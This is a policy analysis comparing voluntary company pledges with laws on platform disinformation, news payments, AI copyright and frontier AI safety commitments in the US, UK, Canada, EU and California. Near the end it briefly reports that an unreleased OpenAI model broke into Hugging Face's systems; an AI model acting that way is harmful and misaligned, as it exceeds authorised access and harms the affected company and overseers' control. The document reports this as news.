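The 2018 code on disinformation was much harder to measure. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others promised to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers, but they set few targets. In September 2020 the Commission concluded that the platforms had applied the code unevenly across countries, that it lacked common definitions, and that outsiders could not get enough data to judge whether it worked. The Commission asked for a stronger version, and 34 organisations signed one in June 2022.

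By then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The codes are unlikely to have been the act's main cause. Ursula von der Leyen had promised it in July 2019, before she became president of the Commission and more than a year before the critical assessment. The EU also had other reasons to legislate, since its existing rules dated from 2000 and member states, Germany among the first, had begun to write conflicting laws.

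The codes did affect how the act works, because the Commission brought both into the act's framework in 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but a large platform that signs must have independent auditors check each year whether it is keeping its commitments. If a platform refuses to sign without good reason, the Commission may count that against it when deciding whether it has reduced its risks. The EU's later code for general-purpose AI also links voluntary signature to legal duties.

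A drawback of this partial codification was that companies could see it coming and promise less. Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build the fact-checks that the code envisaged into its search results or YouTube's rankings. The act's duties still apply to both companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million over misleading verification badges and poor transparency. In November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Temu, according to Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

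### Why the outcomes differed

Independent measurement and a stated threat of law do not by themselves explain why Germany passed a law and the United States did not, since both countries had both. By 2000, the FTC had surveyed hundreds of websites, found that most fell short and asked for legislation. The agency changed its mind because of what it measured, as Maas did in Germany, but Congress still passed nothing.

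The German test had one advantage over the American one: the companies had promised to deal with illegal posts quickly, so the removal figures were hard to reinterpret. The American companies had not agreed to meet all four of the FTC's principles, so a new FTC chairman could point to the number of notices instead. After 2001, nobody regularly published figures on whether the advertisers kept their commitments.

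The ability to legislate mattered more. Maas belonged to a coalition with about four-fifths of the seats in parliament, so the threat was credible and the government could carry it out in under four months. The EU moved more slowly, but the European Parliament approved the Digital Services Act by 539 votes to 54, whereas the FTC could only make a recommendation.

Congress could pass privacy laws that were narrow and popular, as the children's law and the do-not-call vote show. A general law raises harder questions, such as whether to override state laws and whether individuals can sue, and disagreement over these questions has blocked bills that had plenty of support. The 53 to 2 committee vote in 2022 suggests that companies had not talked legislators out of wanting a law.

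The other causes matter most for 2001. Had Al Gore won the presidency, the FTC would probably have kept asking for a law, with the NAI's existing code as a safe harbour, though Congress might still have refused. The platforms were also American, so American legislators had to consider jobs, donors and a fast-growing industry, while European governments had few comparable companies to protect.

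## Payments to publishers and authors

In August 2024 a California legislator dropped a bill that would have made Google pay for news, and Google promised money for newsrooms in return. A year later the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books it had downloaded. Anthropic's payment was far larger, but Google's probably did more to hold back a law, because it replaced a pending bill, while Anthropic's ended a lawsuit under existing law.

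### California trades a bill for a fund

Assembly Bill 886, by the Democrat Buffy Wicks, would have made the largest online platforms either pay news publishers a fee or go to arbitration, where an outside panel would set the publishers' share of the platform's advertising revenue. According to CalMatters' *AB 886*, the bill would also have banned platforms from retaliating against publishers, for example by downgrading their content. The state Assembly passed the bill in 2023, but Wicks paused it because media companies disagreed about how to divide the money. A second bill, by Senator Steve Glazer, would have charged platforms for collecting users' data to fund $500 million in tax credits for newsrooms.

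AB 886 left the size of the fee open, so no one could say exactly how much it would raise. CalMatters (2024) put Google's possible cost at tens of millions of dollars a year or more, while *Google used influence, ultimatum to cut deal on California news* (2024), a Bloomberg report in the Anchorage Daily News, described Wicks and Glazer as seeking hundreds of millions. The media scholar Anya Schiffrin estimated that Google owes California publishers $1.4 billion a year, but that is a judgement about what news is worth to Google, and a law might have collected much less. Canada may be the best guide, because its law was the model for AB 886 and its population is about the same as California's. Google pays about $74 million a year there.

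Google fought the bill. In April 2024 it removed links to California news sites from some users' search results. That summer it spent $10.7 million on lobbying, up from an average of about $261,000 a quarter earlier in the year.

On 21 August Wicks announced a deal instead. *Assemblymember Wicks secures agreement with State, major tech companies* (2024), from her office, valued it at nearly $250 million over five years. The total included a "National AI Innovation Accelerator" to help organisations experiment with AI, though AB 886 had contained nothing about AI. Accounts of the accelerator's budget range from $12.5 million to $70 million. Only $55 million of the total was new money from Google for newsrooms. Google also promised to continue $10 million a year in existing grants, and the state was to add $70 million.

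In May 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, citing the state's budget problems, cut California's first payment to the new fund from $30 million to $10 million. Google had promised $15 million for that year but said it would pay only as much as the state did. Wicks's spokesperson told CalMatters (2026) that Google had made clear from the start that its contributions depended on state funding. As of January 2026, no newsroom had received any of the money. That summer the state allocated another $20 million for two more years, and *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (Governor of California, 2026) says Google will match it.

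| Payments into the fund | Promised for the first three years | Committed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | $50 million | $30 million |
| Google | $35 million | $30 million |

Google has stayed fairly close to its schedule, and the state accounts for most of the shortfall. The first awards came 27 months after the deal. Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026) reports that 214 outlets will share $18.75 million, an average of about $88,000 each, once they finalise their grant agreements.

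### Who accepted the deal, and why

Wicks told the Associated Press that she saw no path forward for her bill, AB 886, and that the money was "better than zero", according to ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*. The California News Publishers Association, which had sponsored the bill, called the deal a first step, though its chair, Julie Makinen, conceded that it was not what publishers had hoped for.

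According to NewsGuild's *America's journalists oppose California's backroom deal between AI companies and news bosses*, no organisation representing journalists had agreed to the deal. Union leaders called it "disastrous" in a joint letter to the legislature. In The Markup's *California Tried To Make Google Pay News Outlets* (2024), Matt Pearce, president of the Media Guild of the West, which represents reporters in Southern California, said that "Google won, a monopoly won". Five months later, the Media Guild of the West (2025) was still asking for a law. In a letter to the governor and legislative leaders, it proposed a charge on large platforms that they could offset by contributing to the fund.

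This is close to the split coalition in the bargaining model. The money would go to publishers, so it gave them a stronger reason to settle than it gave reporters. Smaller online publishers also feared losing their links from Google, after seeing what happened when Facebook stopped carrying news in Canada. Their trade association, whose major funders include Google and Meta, supported the deal. However, the bargaining model leaves out the threat. Google offered publishers something for giving up the bill and also made clear that they might be worse off if it passed.

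The bill and the money were almost certainly part of one exchange, since Wicks's office said the agreement replaced both bills. It is much less clear that California would have had a law without the agreement. AB 886 had kept advancing with support from both parties until that week, but Newsom had promised not to raise taxes, and Bloomberg reported that he was not eager to support either bill. Google would probably have sued too, since one of its executives had told legislators that the bill was "profoundly unconstitutional".

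Whether the deal was a mistake depends on how likely AB 886 was to become law and survive in court. For a rough calculation, suppose the bill would have raised $74 million a year, the amount Google pays in Canada. Google's new money for newsrooms averaged $11 million a year, so on that money alone the deal was worth taking only if the bill's chances were below 15 percent (11 / 74 ≈ 0.15). The state promised another $14 million a year on average, which raises the threshold to about 34 percent. The bill's chances could easily have been below 34 percent, though it is harder to believe they were below 15. Wicks may therefore have made a reasonable choice for newsrooms, but mainly because taxpayers were to pay more than half of the new money.

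People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Google also wanted taxpayers to contribute because it thought this would discourage other states from seeking similar deals, and that it was willing to walk away unless the state paid. If Google was right, the California deal may also have held back laws elsewhere, although there is no direct evidence that another state dropped a bill because of it.

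California did eventually pass a law to support newsrooms, but platforms don't pay for it. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 2222, with Wicks as a joint author, which gives news organisations tax credits for employing journalists from 2027 to 2031. *California invests in local news* (Peck, 2026) reports projections of more than $200 million over five years. The money comes from ending a tax break for companies that pay executives more than $1 million, according to Rebuild Local News' *Historic Local News Coalition of National, State Organizations Urge Gov. Newsom*. Publishers and unions that had disagreed about the Google deal both signed that group's letter supporting the bill. The Google deal did not end the campaign for public support of local news, but the new law does not include the earlier demand that Google pay for it.

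### Australia and Canada

Australia passed its News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. The law let the treasurer "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers and accept an arbitrator's decision if the talks failed. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in protest. The government then amended the bill so that the treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers, and no treasurer designated either company.

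The law therefore gave companies a reason to sign deals, and those deals kept its binding part from being used. The arrangement's weakness became clear in March 2024, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would not renew its deals. The government could have designated Meta under the law, but Meta could have avoided the binding rules by removing news again.

In August 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a stricter law that applies to platforms whether or not they carry news. According to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026), the four companies must pay a levy of 2.5 percent of their local advertising revenue unless they strike deals with eight news businesses. The White House had called an earlier draft "foreign extortion" (Gray, *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*, 2026). The levy does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute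 News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). The earlier deals may have delayed this law by a few years, and Meta's decision to abandon them helped bring it about.

Canada's Online News Act passed in June 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and pays nothing under the law. Google threatened to do the same, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in exchange for an exemption from bargaining with publishers one by one. The government had earlier estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million, so Google got a considerable discount even after the law had passed. But if Google stops paying, it can lose the exemption and have to bargain.

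In its letter, the Media Guild compares what Google pays in the three places. The figures below are in US dollars, and the per-resident amounts are based on the populations in the letter.

| | State of the law when Google agreed | Google's yearly payment | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Bill pending, then dropped | $11 million on average (promised) | $0.28 |
| Canada | Law passed | About $70 million | $1.75 |
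| Australia | Law passed or about to pass | About $112 million | $4.15 |

The guild was a party to the dispute, and the Australian figure is an estimate of confidential deals. The Californian figure leaves out Google's existing grants, which would nearly double it. Even so, Google pays several times more per person where a law supported publishers. Google's political influence in its home state may explain some of the difference, and it would have weakened a Californian law as well.

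Google also created a €60 million fund in 2013 for French publishers, who had been pressing for regulation. In 2019, France gave publishers a legal right to seek payment, as a new EU directive required. A fund can evidently delay a law for years without preventing it.

### Anthropic pays for pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* began in August 2024, when three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

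US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier does something new with the work and whether the copying harms the market for the original. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on the authors' books was fair use because its purpose was so different from the books' original purpose. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he found that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and that buying the same book later would not excuse the theft. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

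In July the judge allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two of the pirate libraries. A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was deliberate. The final list contained 482,460 works, so damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion.

Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion. That is about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees, which is four times the legal minimum per work and 2 percent of the maximum. Authors often have to share this money with their publishers. The settlement pays nothing for many of the seven million copies, because they were duplicates or because the books' copyrights had not been registered in the United States in time.

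Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded from the two libraries. In return, owners of the listed works gave up their claims over what the company had done with those works before 25 August 2025, including training. They kept the right to sue over anything Claude produces. The settlement does not license any future training.

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, after criticising it for leaving too many details open. Copyright owners had until 30 March 2026 to claim their share, and the court scheduled its final approval hearing for that spring. Anthropic pays in instalments, the last of which is due in September 2027.

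The settlement binds only Anthropic and the copyright owners who did not opt out. It does not require other AI companies to pay $3,000 a book, or anything. Judge Alsup's June ruling does not bind other judges either, because it came from a trial court and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing works, but that the authors suing Meta had failed to present evidence of that harm.

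Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of where it got the books, not because it trained on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a used copy of a book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without paying the author. Authors who want payment for training still need a more favorable ruling or a new law.

### Did Anthropic's settlement reduce the pressure?

Authors obtained the Anthropic settlement through copyright law, which was already binding. Unlike the attorneys general in the 1997 tobacco deal, they did not need Congress to complete their settlement. No legislator dropped a bill in exchange for it, and no bill that would have made AI companies pay for training was close to passing in Congress.

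Lawsuits against AI companies continued after the settlement, which had shown lawyers that such cases could pay. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and several other authors who had rejected the settlement sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity. They complained that the settlement's $3,000 was only 2 percent of what the law allows for deliberate infringement. In January 2026 Universal Music and other music publishers sued Anthropic for over $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, relying partly on what had come out in *Bartz* about the company's downloads.

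Licensing might do more to reduce the demand for a law. In late 2024 HarperCollins was offering authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence, and in May 2025 The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon. That autumn Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against AI music companies in deals that included licences. These deals were under way before the *Bartz* settlement or concerned other industries, so it probably explains little of the trend. But licensing could eventually split copyright owners much as Google's fund split the news industry, because a large publisher with a valuable catalogue can negotiate its own licence, while most individual authors have little hope of doing so without a law or a collective scheme.

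So far, members of Congress have kept proposing laws. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a company had trained on their work. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced it in July 2025, a month before the settlement, and a House version followed in January 2026. In February 2026 two senators introduced the CLEAR Act, which would make developers report the copyrighted works in their training data. Neither bill had become law by spring 2026.

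The White House was already an obstacle to binding rules before Anthropic settled. In July 2025 President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. In March 2026 his administration told Congress it considered training on copyrighted works lawful but would leave the question to the courts. The settlement ended one of the most advanced cases, so it may have delayed a ruling on that question, even if it did not weaken support for a law.

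The settlement may also have removed a reason for Congress to help the AI companies. A jury award of tens of billions of dollars would have threatened Anthropic's survival, and the industry would probably have asked Congress for protection, as cigarette companies did in 1997. Congress might then have passed a law that left authors worse off.

In Britain, authors suffered their most important defeat two months before the settlement. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they used, but the government used its majority in the Commons to remove the requirement each time. In place of that requirement, the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, only obliges the government to publish a report and an economic assessment.

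The pressure then grew. The British government had originally preferred to let companies train on any work unless its owner objected. Its consultation drew about 11,500 responses. Of those who answered the online survey, 3 percent supported that plan and 88 percent wanted companies to need a licence in every case. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Writers and musicians in Britain had campaigned against the plan since before the Anthropic settlement, which paid for past piracy in the United States and gave them little reason to stop.

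## The 2023 and 2024 AI safety commitments in four jurisdictions

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers before releasing them. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including those seven, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies on when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union were debating whether to bind these companies by law. Only the EU has passed a general AI law, which it proposed two years before the 2023 promises.

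### What the companies promised the White House

The first seven companies to join were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments.

| What companies promised | What the text left open |
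|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts try to make new models do harm ("red-teaming") | How much testing to do, and which results should stop a release |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | What to share, and when |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Which security standard to meet |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Which flaws count, and how large the rewards should be |
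| Mark AI-generated sound and images | The deadline |
| Publish a report on each major new model | Which safety results a company may withhold |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | How much research to do |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | What a company must do beyond its normal business |

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could therefore release a new model without testing if it was less powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version named anyone to check compliance. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments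 did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### What the Seoul commitments added

The companies that signed at the AI summit in Seoul repeated almost all of the White House list and added a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

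That commitment looks demanding, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies would consult their home governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and they could withhold sensitive commercial information. A company could thus comply by setting a threshold it did not expect to reach, or by moving the threshold when a model got close to it.

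The Seoul commitments also covered companies from more countries than the American ones. Signatories included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

### Did the companies keep their White House commitments?

The most thorough answer comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The paper's four researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

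OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent, and Apple came last with four. The average was 52 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weights, Amazon and Google met one, and the other 11 companies met none. The average was therefore

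(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8 / 48 ≈ 17 percent.

(One of the paper's charts gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23 percent.)

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that didn't publicize it scored zero. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

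The method also inflated some companies' scores. Fourteen of the 16 got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, though half of the 16 made no models that produce either. Every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices. A high score therefore does not show that a company changed anything because of its promise.

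The scores came out in 2025, after Canada's AI bill had died and President Trump had revoked the American rule. Legislators deciding in 2023 and 2024 whether voluntary promises were enough had no comparable evidence. But the German government had figures on hate speech removals within about a year of the platforms' promise.

### Safety frameworks since 2025

It is easier to check whether companies published their Seoul frameworks. By December 2025 four more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve published frameworks among the 20 signatories. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with none, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

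The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat its company grades with caution, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges by comparing the old and new frameworks.

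OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a company whose rivals had exceeded the risk limits.

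Anthropic then rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves many of the stricter safeguards to the industry list. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research centre GovAI point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. In the bargaining model's terms, people had overvalued the promise.

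Williams and Freund still preferred an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing protections and agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also argued that if Anthropic could not act alone, it should push harder for regulation.

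Glachant's model predicts this kind of retreat, because the promise to pause became more expensive to keep as models approached the thresholds, and a federal law became less likely after the 2024 election. Anthropic (2026) gave both reasons, writing that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement and that the political climate was "anti-regulatory".

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate document explaining how its practices matched the new requirements in California and the EU. But the companies weakened their promise to pause, which, unlike publishing a framework, was not becoming law.

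A company that weakens its pledge may still pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold. However, OpenAI alone decided what to pause and for how long, and it announced at the same time that it was rewriting its framework.

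### Four different outcomes

| | Position in July 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order in preparation, no general law close to passing | Order revoked in January 2025, no general law |
| United Kingdom | Government opposed to a new law for the time being | Law promised in 2024 but not passed, narrower powers proposed |
| Canada | Bill before Parliament since June 2022 | Bill died in January 2025 |
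| European Union | Parliament and member states negotiating the final text | Law in force since August 2024 |

### United States

The Biden White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

On 30 October 2023, about three months after AI companies' first promises, Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, probably more than any model then on the market had needed, had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of red-teaming. Companies that had promised to test their models now had to report the results, but the order did not require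 the models to pass the tests.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation, a reason unrelated to whether companies were keeping their promises. The voluntary commitments remained, since nobody had withdrawn them.

Congress passed no general AI law under either president. In the autumn of 2023 senators held private meetings with AI executives, and two senators proposed licences for the most advanced models. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate group listed topics on which committees might write bills. No sponsor of a major bill appears to have cited the commitments as a reason to wait. The commitments may have made a law seem less urgent, but Congress had also failed for more than 20 years to pass a privacy law that many of its members wanted.

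### United Kingdom

British officials came closest to saying that voluntary promises were a reason not to legislate. But the Conservative government had already decided against a new law in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, and left AI to existing regulators. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology that governments did not yet fully understand. He also said that companies should not assess themselves, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test their models.

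The institute had no legal power to demand access to models, so it relied on a promise leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Later in 2024, the institute tested some models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

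In February 2024 the British government said it would consider legislation only if it doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively and concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Under that test, a believable promise alone is enough to postpone a law. The test resembles the older British principle of using regulation only as a last resort. In May, Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

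This is good evidence that the promises helped the government defend its position, but they did not create it. They also did not stop Labour, then in opposition, from campaigning on a promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election in July 2024, and that November the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the voluntary agreements were working and that a law would make them binding. He was using the pledges as a first draft of the law, as Senator Pryor had done with Merck's offer.

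The promised bill did not follow. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and ministers were also dealing with the dispute over AI and copyright. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. That month it proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give legal force to something like the access that companies had promised at Bletchley Park.

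*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British rules. They include the lack of legal powers to access models, require reports of serious incidents and stop a dangerous system.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His argument depends on companies being able to withdraw their services, as Meta did when it removed news from Facebook in Canada, rather than on their keeping their promises. Companies don't have to threaten to withdraw if ministers already expect them to. Britain's voluntary arrangement probably delayed a law in early 2024, but fear of losing access to models and the wish to stay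 close to Washington better explain the delay since then.

### Canada

Canada's government proposed binding AI rules before companies made any voluntary commitments there. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks. Fines for the worst offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

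In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for companies that developed or operated generative AI. The code was explicitly a stopgap until the act took effect. The first signatories included Cohere, a Toronto company that had just signed the White House commitments, but not the largest American developers, so the Canadian code was narrower than the promises made in Washington and Seoul.

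Two months after the code's release, Champagne proposed amendments that would have made the bill explicitly cover general-purpose AI systems. If he had wanted the code to replace the bill, he would have let the bill stall or weakened it.

Critics also complained that the government had barely consulted anyone outside industry before introducing the bill, that the bill left crucial definitions to later regulations, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would have enforced it. A House of Commons committee then stalled on the privacy half of the bill. In January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and ended the parliamentary session, so the bill lapsed along with every other unfinished government bill.

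Canada's voluntary code survived the failure of the bill. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and would not bring back the old bill as a whole. Nothing suggests that the code caused the bill to fail, but a government that can point to a code may find it easier not to try again with a new bill.

### European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The original text barely covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, because it regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or policing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. It approved its version in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, a month before the companies went to the White House. Parliament then negotiated with the member states while the companies were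 making their promises.

European officials also asked for voluntary promises for the years before the AI Act took effect. In May 2023 Commissioner Thierry Breton proposed a pact under which companies would follow the act early. His colleague Margrethe Vestager wanted a voluntary code with the United States because the act would take effect far too late. Both treated the promises as temporary, as Champagne did in Canada.

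In November 2023 a voluntary code nearly replaced the binding rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law that mattered most to these companies. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing those rules. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and suggested basing the codes on principles the G7 had just agreed. Of all the officials in the four jurisdictions, those from these three countries came closest to proposing that a pledge replace a specific legal duty already in the draft.

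The three governments also had an industrial motive. France wanted to protect Mistral, which had lobbied against the rules, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The voluntary codes gave them an alternative to offer, but they would probably have opposed the rules even without one.

Parliament refused to accept codes alone. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Companies could follow a code of practice to show that they were complying, so the governments that wanted self-regulation got a code, but one backed by a law and fines. Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states gave their final approval on 21 May, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments.

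The EU had two advantages over Canada and Britain. Its bill was nearly finished when companies made their promises, and large majorities in Parliament supported it, so a few reluctant governments could change the text but not easily block it. The EU also has about 450 million residents, so leaving it would cost a company far more than leaving Britain or Canada. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and the act's duties still apply to the company.

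## From company safety policies to law in California, New York and the European Union

In September 2025 California became the first American state to require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Most of those companies had already promised in Seoul to publish one, and California's legislators wrote that they were building on the practice. This is the clearest case in AI of company promises becoming law. But a year earlier the same legislature had passed a much stricter bill, and the 2025 law dropped or greatly weakened most of the provisions that went beyond the companies' promises.

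### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

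| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Had companies promised it by 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Written before training, in enough detail for an outsider to check | Published framework that the company must follow | Yes |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None | No, only some outside testing |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down completely | None | No, only not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks |
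| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | No new liability for harm | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours if the incident raised the risk of catastrophic harm | Within 15 days, in most cases only after death or injury | Only to share information about risks |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees in safety roles | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeats | $1 million per violation | No |

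The largest difference is liability. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The attorney general could have held a company liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

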